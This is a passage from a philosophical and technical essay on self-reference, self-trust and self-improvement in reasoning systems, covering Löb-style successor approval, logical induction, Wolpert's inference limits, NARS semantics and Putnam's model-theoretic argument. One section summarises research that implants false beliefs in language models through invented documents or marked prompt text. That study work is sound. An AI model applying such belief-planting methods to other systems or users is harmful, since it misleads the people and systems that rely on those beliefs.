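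The program can avoid the obstacle by choosing a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Let $T_0$ be ordinary arithmetic. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the assumption that whatever $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same assumption about $T_1$, and so on. A program that uses $T_3$ can approve a successor that uses $T_2$, and so on down to $T_0$, where the sequence ends because the list has no weaker theory. A program that started with $T_{100}$ could therefore approve only a hundred generations. Each generation loses some of its ability to approve further successors, but the later programs might forecast cracks as well as ever, since facts about metal are unlikely to depend on the lost assumptions.

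Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline. *Paradoxes of rational agency* describes two of their constructions, each an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a chosen level of deductive power. But Yudkowsky and Herreshoff consider the puzzle only partly solved. The obstacle also depends on the rule that an agent may act only on proof, which people don't follow when they hand decisions to their future selves, as they often do, without proving that those selves will reason soundly.

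### Trust by degrees

One response is to replace proof with probability. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a result by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. They showed that a function $P$ can assign coherent probabilities to every sentence of a language that can itself talk about $P$. For any sentence $\varphi$ and any fractions $a$ and $b$, their $P$ satisfies a reflection principle:

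$$\text{If } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{"}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{"}) = 1.$$

In other words, $P$ assigns certainty to every true statement that places one of its own probabilities strictly between two fractions.

To see how this handles paradox, let $\lambda$ be the sentence "$P(\lambda)$ is less than 0.5". If $P(\lambda)$ were 0.3, the principle would require $P$ to assign probability 1 to the statement that $P(\lambda)$ is below 0.5. That statement is $\lambda$, so $P(\lambda)$ would have to be 1. If $P(\lambda)$ were 0.7, the same reasoning would require it to be 0. The only consistent value is 0.5. $P$ then assigns probability 1 to $P(\lambda)$ lying between 0.49 and 0.51, or within any narrower range around 0.5, but only probability 0.5 to its being slightly below 0.5. This slight imprecision about its own values avoids the contradiction that a yes-or-no definition of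 truth would produce. MIRI calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

The result has two drawbacks. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, an account by one of the four, notes that their proof shows that such a $P$ exists but not how to compute it. And *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proves that although such a $P$ obeys the reflection principle, it must give zero probability to the combination of its own coherence and a version of the principle stated in its own language.

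*Logical Induction* (2016) presents an algorithm that a computer can run in principle. It treats probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence turns out to be true. Each day a separate process proves more theorems, and the algorithm sets new prices. The prices must prevent any trader with an efficiently computable strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Such a trader could profit forever from any lasting pattern of error it could find, so these patterns must fade over time.

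*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, explains that several kinds of self-knowledge follow from this one requirement. The algorithm learns its own current probabilities, with an error that shrinks towards zero. Its probability for a paradoxical sentence such as "today's probability for this sentence is below 80%" approaches 80%.

The algorithm also gains some confidence in the theory behind its proofs. If the theory is consistent, the algorithm learns to give a probability near zero to statements such as "a search for contradictions in the theory will succeed within a million steps". This holds for any computable schedule of growing time limits. But the theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the algorithm never becomes certain that no contradiction exists, however long its proof.

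The algorithm's trust in its own future beliefs works similarly. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a sentence more than 90% probability, it would now give the sentence at least about 90%. This fails if it can know the future probability exactly. For example, suppose a sentence is true only if the algorithm will later give it a probability below 90%. Learning that the probability will be above 90% then shows that the sentence is false. The theorem therefore applies only when the algorithm's information about its future probabilities is slightly imprecise.

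This is closer to what a self-improving system needs than a proof that it is always right, because the system can expect further thought to improve its beliefs. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and the algorithm wastes resources. It also doesn't make decisions, so it leaves open the question of when an agent should hand over to a successor.

### A question a device must get wrong

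Suppose a device can only answer "yes" or "no", and someone asks whether it will answer "no" to this very question. If it answers "yes", it is wrong, because it did not answer "no". If it answers "no", it is also wrong, because it did answer "no" and the correct answer was therefore "yes". The device cannot answer the question correctly, although a bystander who watches the display can.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, built a general theory from this kind of example. It covers any physical system that gains information by observing, predicting, remembering or controlling. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a simpler version. Let $U$ be the set of all possible histories of a universe. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup function $X(u)$ gives how the device is set up in history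 $u$, including the question it is considering. The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, with 1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". The device infers a quantity $\Gamma$ if, for every value $\gamma$ that $\Gamma$ can take, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to "is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u) = 1 \text{ exactly when } \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\big]$$

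For example, the crack program infers whether a part will crack if, under one setup, it answers "yes" for exactly the parts that crack and, under another, it answers "yes" for exactly the parts that hold.

Now let $\Gamma$ be the device's own answer, $Y$, and let $\gamma$ be −1. To infer $\Gamma$, the device would need a setup in which it answers "yes" exactly when it answers "no". No such setup exists, so every device has something it cannot infer. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore calculate the entire future. Wolpert concludes that even a deterministic universe could not contain such an intellect. Assistants would not help, because the intellect and its assistants together count as a single device.

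The argument requires only that the device and its answers are part of the history that the answers describe. It does not depend on chaos, quantum uncertainty or limited computing power, and it holds even in a universe with finitely many states. The device also doesn't need to be able to refer to itself. In one of Wolpert's examples, someone asks it in the morning whether the state of the universe at noon will fall outside a certain set. The set contains exactly the noon states that follow if the device answers "yes". Either answer is therefore wrong, even though the question is only about the state at noon.

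A second theorem shows that two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. Suppose Bob is set up to say whether Alice is answering "yes", while Alice is set up to say whether Bob is answering "no". Bob is right only if their answers match, and Alice is right only if they differ, so they cannot both be right.

*Strong inference* is the ability of one device to emulate another. For every setup of the second device, and for either question about its answer ("is it yes?" or "is it no?"), the first has a setup that both puts the second into that setup and answers the question correctly. No two devices can strongly infer each other. Wolpert's 2007 paper therefore states that no universe can contain more than one strong inference device, meaning one that can emulate all the others, like a universal computer. Many devices may still each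 emulate some weaker device.

All of these theorems concern guaranteed correctness. The limit on pairs almost disappears when devices only need to be right with high probability, and Wolpert gives an example in which two devices infer each other with accuracy arbitrarily close to perfect. If their setups are statistically independent, however, there is still a substantial limit. With two equally likely setups each, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Allowing errors doesn't help a single device that must answer whether its own answer will be "no", because it is wrong every time. It can do better only if it may reply with a probability, as the logical induction algorithm does.

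### Measuring a state from inside

A system may also be unable to register everything about its present state. Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that observers cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains them. The result applies to classical and quantum systems, whether or not they evolve at random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains the classical case by the observer having fewer degrees of freedom than the system that contains it.

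Suppose a controller has ten bits of memory and uses four of them to record the state of all ten. The memory has 1,024 possible states, but the record has only 16 possible values, so at least one value must stand for 64 or more different states. The controller cannot solve this by using all ten bits for the record, because it would then have no memory left for anything else.

Quines are consistent with this. A quine prints a fixed text that its programmer designed to match its code, without measuring which of many possible states the machine is in. If a fault changed a bit elsewhere in memory, the quine could still print the same text. A program can inspect its memory one piece at a time, but the earlier pieces may have changed by the time it reaches the last, and part of the memory now holds its readings. An instrument outside the machine can store its readings outside the memory it is measuring.

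### Predicting a universe that contains the predictor

An agent that is part of its environment can still learn to predict both itself and that environment. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) examines the problems such agents face in modeling a world that contains them. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give a mathematical theory of these agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. In most theories of learning, an agent predicts how the environment will respond to its actions but treats its choice of action as separate from the environment. In their theory, each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including how the agent itself behaves. The agent predicts its next action as well as its next observation, and it uses the action it then takes as evidence about both its own behavior and the environment.

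The predictions of an ideal agent that weighs every computable universe converge to the true probabilities if the true universe is among its hypotheses, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This condition is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent. The agent is not computable, so a universe that contains it would not be among its hypotheses.

Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids the yes-or-no paradox because it can answer at random in borderline cases. With the oracle, the agent can also consider universes that contain agents like itself. Several such agents can then form consistent predictions of one another, even though each is predicting what the others predict about it. This is compatible with Wolpert's theorems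 because the predictions are probabilities that improve with experience, and no single answer has to be correct.

Self-prediction also changes what the agent believes about everything else. Suppose it plays a game against an exact copy of itself, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. An agent that treats its choice as independent of its surroundings will defect, while the embedded agent cooperates because it treats its choice as evidence of what the copy will do. Decision theorists disagree about whether cooperating here is rational, but the prediction about the copy is correct. No ordinary computer can implement the oracle exactly, so real systems can only approximate this ideal agent.

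### Does Gödel's theorem rule out self-improvement?

A system can improve itself without proving that its own reasoning is sound, because a new version can be better whether or not the old version can prove it. A coding agent, for example, can keep the changes that pass its tests. A popular argument uses Gödel to claim that recursive self-improvement is impossible, since no system can fully verify itself. That premise is roughly right if "verify" means proving the soundness of all one's own reasoning, but it doesn't follow that no system can reliably make itself better.

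A program can improve a sound theory $T$ by adding the axiom "$T$ is consistent". The new theory is also sound, and it proves something that $T$, by Gödel's theorem, could not. If the program instead added "$T$ is inconsistent", the new theory would still be consistent, because $T$ cannot prove its own consistency, but it would contain a false statement about $T$. A program that checked only for internal consistency would have no reason to prefer the true axiom. Searching for contradictions in $T$ and finding none would give it some evidence for the true axiom, but would never refute the false one, because that axiom sets no limit on the length of the proof of a contradiction.

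Moser and colleagues prove a limit that applies more directly to self-improvement. They use the setting from the previous section, where a program scores a point only if it stops and outputs 1, and consider a gate that must accept or reject every proposed rewrite of a program that scores 0. Using Kleene's theorem, they build a candidate that runs the gate on its own code. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts it, so it is not an improvement, and outputs 1 if the gate rejects it, so the gate has rejected an improvement. Therefore no gate that always gives an answer can accept every improvement and nothing else. The limit also holds for a randomized gate that may be wrong up to a third of the time, and for a search that only has to return some improvement whenever a proposal generator offers one.

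A gate that accepts only proven improvements, as in the Gödel machine, still avoids harmful changes if its axioms are sound. But if its search for proofs has a time limit, it will reject Moser and colleagues' candidate, which is an improvement. Moser and colleagues also show that a search can meet both requirements if it considers a limited number of proposals and scores each by what it does in a limited number of steps, because it can then run every candidate and find any improvement there is. However, these are improvements only in the time-limited score, which can rise while the program gets worse, as the ten-task example showed.

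## What does it mean for knowledge to be complete only relative to experience?

A system can draw every conclusion that its experience supports and still be wrong about the world. *Experience-Grounded Semantics* (Wang, 2004) formalizes this idea. Pei Wang designed NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, for conditions in which knowledge and resources are always insufficient. NARS has fixed memory and processing power, problems can reach it at any moment, and new information may contradict any of its existing beliefs.

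### Two definitions of truth

A semantics is a theory of what the words of a language mean and what makes its sentences true. Most logicians use *model-theoretic semantics*, which grew out of Tarski's work. A model describes some objects and the relations among them, and an interpretation links each word to something in the model. A sentence is true if it matches a fact in the model. For example, "This part has a crack" is true if, in the model, the object that "this part" refers to has a crack.

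This works well in mathematics, where people can stipulate the model. Wang objects that it doesn't work for a machine that has to learn about its surroundings, because the model must be a consistent, complete, accurate and unchanging description of the relevant part of the world, which the machine doesn't have. An engineer who had one could mark the machine's sentences true or false, but the machine could not. If a truth value had to hold whatever evidence came later, a system open to new information could never assign one.

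In *experience-grounded semantics*, a statement's truth value measures how far the system's own evidence supports it. A word's meaning is its relations to other words in the system's experience.

### Everything that follows from $K$

Wang starts with an idealised case in which the system receives all its information at the beginning and none of it is in doubt. Statements have the form $S \to P$, meaning "S is a kind of P". The relation is transitive, so if S is a kind of M and M is a kind of P, then S is a kind of P. The system's *idealised experience*, $K$, is a finite set of such statements. Its *knowledge*, $K^*$, is $K$ plus every statement that follows from it by transitivity.

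Suppose $K$ contains two statements:

$$\text{raven} \to \text{bird}, \qquad \text{bird} \to \text{animal}$$

The system looks for pairs in which one statement ends with the word that begins the other, adds the conclusion, and repeats until nothing new appears. Here it adds $\text{raven} \to \text{animal}$ and stops, so $K^*$ has three statements.

In this idealised logic, a statement is true if it is in $K^*$ or has the trivial form $X \to X$, and every other statement is false. Wang (2012), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, notes that the logic is consistent, sound, complete and decidable. A system that uses it can therefore answer every question of this form. It answers yes when asked whether a raven is a kind of animal, but no when asked whether a raven is a kind of scavenger, because $K$ contains nothing about scavengers. Treating the unknown as false is called the closed-world assumption.

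The system also treats any mistake in $K$ as true. If someone had added $\text{bat} \to \text{bird}$, it would conclude correctly, but for the wrong reason, that bats are animals. The logic is sound and complete only with respect to $K$. More derivation can fill in $K^*$, but it cannot add facts that don't follow from $K$ or remove errors from $K$.

### Frequency and confidence

Information about the real world arrives over time, and some of it conflicts. NARS therefore drops the closed-world assumption and gives each statement a truth value made up of two numbers. Let $w^+$ be the amount of evidence for the statement and $w$ the total amount for and against it. The *frequency* $f$ and *confidence* $c$ are:

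$$f = \frac{w^+}{w}, \qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

The constant $k$ is the amount of future evidence against which the system weighs what it already has. Wang usually sets it to 1.

In the simplest case, a black raven is one piece of evidence for the statement "ravens are black things", and a raven of another colour is one piece against it. After ten ravens, nine of them black, $f = 0.9$ and $c = 10/11$, or about 0.91. In classical logic, the one exception would make "all ravens are black" false, however many black ravens there were.

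If an eleventh raven is white, the frequency falls to 9/11, or about 0.82, but the confidence rises to 11/12, or about 0.92. Confidence rises despite the unfavourable evidence because it measures how hard the frequency is to change. With $k = 1$, the gap between the highest and lowest frequency that one more raven could produce is $1 - c$.

| Ravens seen | Black | Frequency | Confidence | Possible frequency after one more raven |
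|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.909 | 0.818 to 0.909 |
| 11 | 9 | 0.818 | 0.917 | 0.750 to 0.833 |
| 100 | 90 | 0.9 | 0.990 | 0.891 to 0.901 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.8991 to 0.9001 |

Confidence approaches 1 but never reaches it, because $k$ is positive and the system has only a finite amount of evidence. A confidence of 1 would mean that no future observation could change the frequency, but an open system can never rule out such an observation. Wang keeps $\langle 1, 1\rangle$, a frequency and confidence of 1, as an ideal standard and, following the philosopher Hilary Putnam, compares it to the frictionless plane in physics. If NARS receives a sentence with a confidence of 1, it ignores it.

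High confidence also doesn't mean that the frequency is close to the true proportion. The last column of the table covers only the next raven. If the first 1,000 ravens came from one unusual valley, the next 100,000 could move the frequency almost anywhere. Wang doesn't assume that the frequency will converge in the long run. He argues that relying on past evidence is better than arbitrary guessing if the environment is relatively stable.

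### How NARS combines evidence

In Wang's system, an inference rule is valid if its conclusion accurately summarises the evidence in its premises, so a valid rule can produce a false conclusion. Suppose NARS has the beliefs that ravens are birds and that birds are animals, both with the truth value $\langle 1, 0.9\rangle$. It derives that ravens are animals with a truth value of $\langle 1, 0.81\rangle$, since each uncertain step lowers the confidence. Given that ravens are birds and that ravens are black, it can also generalise that birds are black, with a truth value of $\langle 1, 0.5\rangle$. This generalisation is poor, but its low confidence shows that it rests on a single example.

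When two beliefs about the same statement come from separate evidence, NARS adds the evidence together. Two sets of ten ravens, each with nine black, become 18 black ravens out of 20, and the confidence rises from 10/11 (0.909) to 20/21 (0.952). Adding would be a mistake if both beliefs came from the same ten birds, because counting those birds ten times would raise the confidence from 0.909 to 0.990 without any new observations.

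To prevent this, NARS stores each belief with a list of the inputs behind it, called its *evidential base*. It merges two beliefs only if their lists do not overlap, and otherwise keeps the more confident one. Without this rule, Wang says, the result would be an endless loop of "self-strengthening". The three crack-forecasting routines had a related fault, since growing agreement among them counted as a sign of accuracy. Because memory is limited, NARS shortens long lists, so it may still count a source twice if the source is many steps back.

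Limited resources also keep NARS from working out everything its experience supports. It forgets some inputs and derives only the conclusions that seem most relevant. For a real system, then, even completeness relative to experience is an ideal. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction, avoids this limit by assuming unlimited computing power.

### An observer who controls the evidence

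Wang raises the hard case for his theory that someone who controlled the system's experience could make it firmly believe something false. Suppose 20% of the parts in a batch will crack, but the supplier picks 100 sound ones for the factory's test rig. NARS then gives "parts from this batch hold" a truth value of $\langle 1, 100/101\rangle$. On Wang's account, this truth value is correct because it is what the evidence supports.

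The supplier may be able to raise the system's confidence without sending any parts. In the version of NARS that Wang describes in his book, the system assigns $\langle 1, 0.9\rangle$ to a sentence that arrives without a truth value, which is equivalent to nine confirmations and no exceptions. It counts each repetition of the sentence as separate evidence. Typing "parts from this batch hold" ten times would therefore raise the confidence to 0.989, the same as testing 90 sound parts.

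Researchers have done something similar with language models, which, unlike NARS, do not calculate frequency and confidence. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that presented a false claim as fact. One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The models often used such claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Most of the beliefs also persisted through four rounds of argument with another model.

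Longer reasoning made almost no difference, even when the researchers told a model to look for contradictions with other facts it knew. In one case, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F. This fits the idea that thinking longer cannot replace new evidence. But the model's other knowledge gave it reason for doubt, so a better reasoner might have noticed the error. Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models little incentive to question deeply held beliefs.

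False claims that contradicted basic knowledge were less stable. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The researchers controlled only part of the model's evidence, and the model could still detect the error from the rest.

A more recent method doesn't require new training for each false claim. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a single model to accept whatever claim appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if the claim were true. On simple questions about false claims not seen in training, the original model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt 9% of the time, and the model trained on 10,000 other claims did so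 86% of the time. These beliefs were easier to dislodge under pressure than beliefs produced by training on each claim separately.

### Wang's reply

Wang accepts that a natural world exists independently of us and is the origin of all our knowledge, but he argues that a system can learn about it only through experience. When the observer calls the system's belief false, the observer relies on evidence that the system doesn't have. If the system later discovers its mistake, it does so by gaining evidence that conflicts with the belief, not by comparing the belief directly with reality. If the factory began testing parts at random and 20 of the next 100 cracked, NARS would lower the frequency from 1 to 0.9, and further tests would bring it closer to 0.8.

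This is a good account of what the system is entitled to believe at any moment, but it is less convincing as an account of truth. Wang says that the observer judges the belief false by knowing what the system will experience later. But if the supplier controls the tests forever, the system will never have an experience that conflicts with its belief, and 20% of the parts will still crack. Wang accepts an independent world, so he can say that there is a fact about the parts, but his truth values do not measure agreement with it. Judging whether a system is grounded requires asking both how well its evidence supports a belief and whether the belief is true in the ordinary sense.

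He also argues that communication makes knowledge less subjective. Systems that exchange information come to share experience and gradually learn how others use the same words. By "objective" he means common or unbiased, not independent of all observers. In *Self in NARS, an AGI System*, Wang, Li and Hammer (2018) add that a NARS-based system usually becomes more objective the more it communicates, though this is hard to measure.

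This helps if the other systems have separate evidence. A second factory that chose its own parts for testing could expose the supplier. But if ten factories all tested parts that the supplier had picked, they would all reach the same wrong conclusion. The evidential bases would not reveal the common source, because NARS treats each incoming report as a separate source and would count the ten reports as independent evidence.

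### Is it only syntax?

A different criticism concerns whether Wang's theory is a semantics at all. The logician Li (2012), in *A Non-Classical Syllogism with Self-control*, argues that if someone wrote down the whole history of the system's knowledge base, the theory would reduce to "pure syntax", meaning rules for handling symbols. Every truth value and meaning would follow from the sentences in that record, without reference to anything outside it. Temple University's *Syntax and Semantics*, a set of course notes on NARS, accepts part of the comparison, likening the theory to proof-theoretic semantics, which explains meaning through the rules of proof rather than objects in a model.

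Li concedes that writing down a model in model-theoretic semantics doesn't connect a language to physical objects either. Logicians usually define their models in set theory, which is another formal system, so a model that is supposed to contain a bottle or a car contains another label for it instead.

The objection is right about the formal definitions. If someone replaced every "bird" in the system's experience with "drib" and every "animal" with "aminal", NARS would reason in the same way. Wang replies that the relations among the words are not arbitrary, because they come from the system's interaction with its environment. He gives the same reply to the symbol grounding problem, the worry that symbols defined only by other symbols never connect to the world. But this reply depends on how the sentences entered the system, which the definitions of truth and meaning leave out. Two systems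 with the same sentences would have the same truth values and meanings, even if one got its sentences from a test rig, which grounds it in the world, and the other got them from a forger.

### What follows for a system that rewrites itself

NARS learns most of what it knows about itself in the same way it learns about everything else. Its concept of itself begins with its built-in operations and grows as it observes what they do. It can notice only part of its own activity, so this knowledge is incomplete, uncertain and open to revision. Even a system that can print all its own code, as a quine does, needs experience to learn what that code will do in a changing environment.

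A belief such as "this rewrite is an improvement" therefore also has a frequency and a confidence below 1. Wang and colleagues criticise Schmidhuber and others for assuming that a system can be sure a change will help and has the computational resources to find out. In the faulty chip example, the Gödel machine could not use its observations to correct a false axiom, whereas NARS could lower its estimate of the rewrite each time a reward failed to arrive.

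The system also has to decide how much testing a new version needs. To compare options, Wang combines frequency and confidence into a single prediction:

$$e = \frac{w^+ + k/2}{w + k}$$

Suppose the old code has passed 19 of 20 tests and the new code has passed every test so far. The new code ties with the old after six tests if $k = 1$, and after nine if $k = 2$. Wang calls $k$ a "personality parameter" because a larger value makes the system more cautious, and he doubts there is one best value.

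NARS cannot change $k$. Wang and colleagues let the system revise its beliefs, build new skills from its basic operations and develop new goals, but they keep its language, inference rules and basic control routines fixed, so it cannot "completely reprogram itself". This restriction keeps its confidence tied to evidence. If the system could reduce $k$ from 1 to 0.01, its confidence after the first ten ravens would rise from 0.909 to 0.999 without any new observations.

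The drawback is that experience cannot correct a mistake in the fixed part. NARS can deliberately lower its confidence in a particular belief, for instance after learning that the supplier chose the parts. But it cannot stop counting repeated assertions as separate evidence if that rule is built in. Li raises a related objection, that Wang supplies theorems from outside as certain truths although NARS may not hold any belief with certainty. Li thinks an intelligent system should arrive at such principles by its own reasoning, but admits that people cannot be sure of theirs either. A system that could rewrite its rules for counting evidence would need a way to test the new rules without relying on the confidence they produced.

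## Can a theory be consistent, fit every observation and still be false?

Realists say yes, because they think a theory is true if the world is as the theory describes it, and neither consistency nor successful prediction guarantees that. Other philosophers argue that once a theory has passed every test anyone could set, it makes no sense to call it false. The dispute matters for a system that rewrites itself, because without outside help it can check only whether a theory is consistent and fits its own records. Consistency alone does not guarantee truth, since the Gödel machine proved a falsehood from consistent axioms on the faulty chip.

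### Coherent beliefs and the isolation objection

According to a *coherence theory of justification*, a belief is justified by its fit with the believer's other beliefs. Laurence BonJour defended a detailed version in his 1985 book *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. As Hauptli (2013) explains in *Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge Chapter 5*, BonJour treated logical consistency as the minimum requirement for coherence. Beliefs cohere better when they support and explain one another, and worse when they fall into unconnected groups or leave anomalies unexplained. Even consistency can be hard to check. Hauptli quotes an estimate that an ideal computer would need twenty billion years to check a system built from 138 independent propositions by truth table, although faster methods exist.

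BonJour thought that truth was correspondence to the world, not coherence, so he had to explain why coherent beliefs should tend to be true. One obstacle is that many coherent systems are possible. Suppose a novelist writes a history of the factory in which no part ever cracks, with test logs, metallurgical explanations and a reason for every oddity. With enough editing, the novel could be as coherent as the factory's real records. Another obstacle is the *isolation objection*, which BonJour called the input objection. Coherence concerns only relations among beliefs, so a coherent system could be "utterly out of contact with the world that it purports to describe".

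BonJour replied that observation keeps adding beliefs that the believer did not choose. Someone who glances at a desk finds herself believing that there is a red book on it, without inferring this from anything. The *Supplement to Hauptli's Lectures on BonJour's The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* quotes him as saying that such beliefs are "caused from outside the system of beliefs but justified only from within". Her belief about the book would be justified by her belief that her spontaneous beliefs about nearby objects in good light are usually true. BonJour required every justified system to contain spontaneous beliefs, along with the belief that they are likely to be true. He expected an invented system to become incoherent once someone tried to live by it.

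It is unclear what counts as meeting this requirement. Suppose the crack program's memory holds a thousand entries marked "received from the rig", along with a rule that such entries are reliable. If the marks are enough, forged entries would meet the requirement, even ones the program wrote itself. If the entries must have come from the rig, the requirement does ensure contact with the metal, but through the program's wiring to the rig rather than through coherence.

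BonJour (1997), in *Haack on Justification and Experience*, conceded that a system of beliefs judged only by its coherence can appear to receive input from the world, and so can any number of rival systems. His earlier reply had relied on people noticing which of their beliefs really arise spontaneously, but coherence does not give them that awareness. He still expected coherence to be a major part of the correct theory of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* notes that most, if not all, influential coherentists give a special role to beliefs close to experience.

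Observation reports can have a special role and still be open to doubt. In *Protocol Sentences*, Neurath (1932) compares scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in dry dock to start again from the best materials. They can replace any plank, but only while standing on others. For Neurath, the planks include reports of who observed what and when. He imagines a scholar called Kalon who writes with both hands at once. The left hand records that Kalon saw only a table in the room, while the right hand records that he saw only a bird, so science cannot keep both reports.

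Neurath also imagines a sorting machine built from accepted laws and reports. People drop new reports into it, and a bell rings if one causes a contradiction. They must then replace the report or rebuild the machine. Neurath offers no general rule for choosing, but a self-improving system needs one. The crack program would stay consistent but learn nothing if it always threw out the report, and if it always changed its theory instead, one broken gauge could make it give up a good one.

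### Rival theories that fit the same observations

Even if every report is accurate, the reports may fit more than one theory. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Suppose the rig has tested parts hardened at 800, 850 and 900 °C, and let $x$ be the number of 50-degree steps above 800 °C. Theory A gives the percentage of parts that crack as $5 + 5x$. Theory B gives the percentage as $5 + 5x + 5x(x-1)(x-2)$.

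| Temperature | Parts that cracked | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 °C | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 850 °C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 900 °C | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 950 °C | not tested | 20% | 50% |

The extra term in B is zero at every temperature tested so far, so both theories fit the existing results exactly. A test at 950 °C would distinguish them. If 20% of the parts cracked, B would be false, but adding any multiple of $x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$ to A would produce a new rival that fits all four results. Most people would prefer A because it is simpler, which may be sensible, but that preference does not come from the four results.

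Some theories have rivals that no test could rule out. *The Limits of Realism* (Button, 2013) mentions Bertrand Russell's hypothesis that the world came into existence five minutes ago. If it began with all its fossils, memories and test logs in place, every observation would be the same as if it were billions of years old. Yet the two accounts cannot both be true.

Other theories agree on every observation and may not conflict at all. *Realism and Reason* (Putnam, 1977) describes a universe consisting of a single straight line. In one story, the line contains points as well as segments. In another, it contains only segments, and "point" is shorthand for a set of segments that close in on a place. Putnam had once compared such stories to different map projections of the Earth. He came to think that a realist who makes this comparison concedes too much, because the stories differ over what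 objects exist. A realist who accepts both can no longer say which objects the world contains independently of any theory.

### Putnam's model-theoretic argument

Putnam argues against *metaphysical realism*, which he defines as the view that even an ideal theory might be false. He uses "model" as logicians do, to mean objects and an interpretation that make all of a theory's sentences true. His argument has five steps.

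1. Let $T_1$ be an ideal theory. It is consistent, complete and simple, and it correctly predicts every observation. The only open question is whether it is true.
2. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent theory in standard first-order logic has a model.
3. Suppose the world has infinitely many pieces, and $T_1$ implies that there are infinitely many things. Then $T_1$ has a model with exactly as many objects as the world has pieces.
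4. Pair each object in the model with a different piece of the world, and let the words of $T_1$ refer to the corresponding pieces. Every sentence of $T_1$ is now true of the world.
5. To maintain that $T_1$ might be false, a realist must say that this is not the intended interpretation. But it fits every observation and makes the ideal theory true. What else could make a different interpretation the intended one?

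Putnam (1980) shows in *Models and Reality* that the trick works even when ordinary words such as "crack" keep their meanings. He builds a model in which names for observable things refer to those things, and words such as "red" and "touches" apply to them correctly. He reinterprets only the rest of the theory's vocabulary.

For example, suppose the crack program's theory is that a part cracks exactly when it contains hydrogen, and suppose nobody can detect hydrogen.

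| Part | Cracks | Contains hydrogen | "Contains hydrogen" on the new interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
| 4 | no | no | no |

On the ordinary interpretation, parts 1 and 3 make the theory false. On the new one, "contains hydrogen" applies to parts 1 and 2 and "cracks" keeps its usual meaning, so the theory is true. If the program adds that hydrogen atoms are lighter than iron atoms, "atom" and "lighter" may need new interpretations too. But as Lewis (1984) notes in *Putnam's Paradox*, almost any world can satisfy almost any theory, as long as the theory is consistent and the world contains enough things. Lewis adds that the proof never uses the assumption that the theory is ideal.

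Even a complete list of the true sentences would not determine what their words refer to. Button illustrates this with three sentences: Ajax is a cat, Betty is a cat, and Chad is not a cat. If "Ajax" instead refers to Betty, "Betty" to Chad and "Chad" to Ajax, and "cat" applies only to Betty and Chad, all three sentences are still true.

Putnam answers the natural objection that "hydrogen" simply means hydrogen by asking what could make that so. He raises the question for computers in particular. If a mind works like a computer, its program for using a symbol deals only with what is inside the machine, so it is unclear how the symbol comes to stand for anything outside.

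### What connects a word to a thing?

One answer is that "hydrogen" refers to hydrogen because hydrogen has the right causal connection to people's use of the word, through samples, instruments and teaching. The arbitrary set containing parts 1 and 2 has no such connection.

Putnam replies that this is "just adding more theory". Suppose the crack program adds the sentence "a word refers to whatever causes its use in the right way". The enlarged theory still has unintended models, in which "causes" stands for some other relation. So the sentence cannot fix what "hydrogen" refers to unless something has already fixed what "causes" refers to.

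Lewis thinks this reply misunderstands the proposal. The causal theorist requires the interpretation to conform to the actual causal relations, whether or not the theory mentions them. Making a sentence about causation true is not enough, just as stating that memory cells are protected is different from protecting them, as the faulty chip showed.

Lewis grants that a realist cannot win the debate under its usual rules. Whatever words she uses to explain reference, a challenger can ask what makes those words refer. Her explanation may still be correct. Lewis seems right about what reference depends on, but his argument doesn't give a speaker or a program a way to prove from its own sentences that they refer as intended.

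Lewis also thinks the paradox arises because Putnam treats an entire language as though it got its reference all at once, from a description made up of words that do not yet refer to anything. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because "murder" and the other words in the description already refer to something. Lewis concludes that something besides description must constrain reference.

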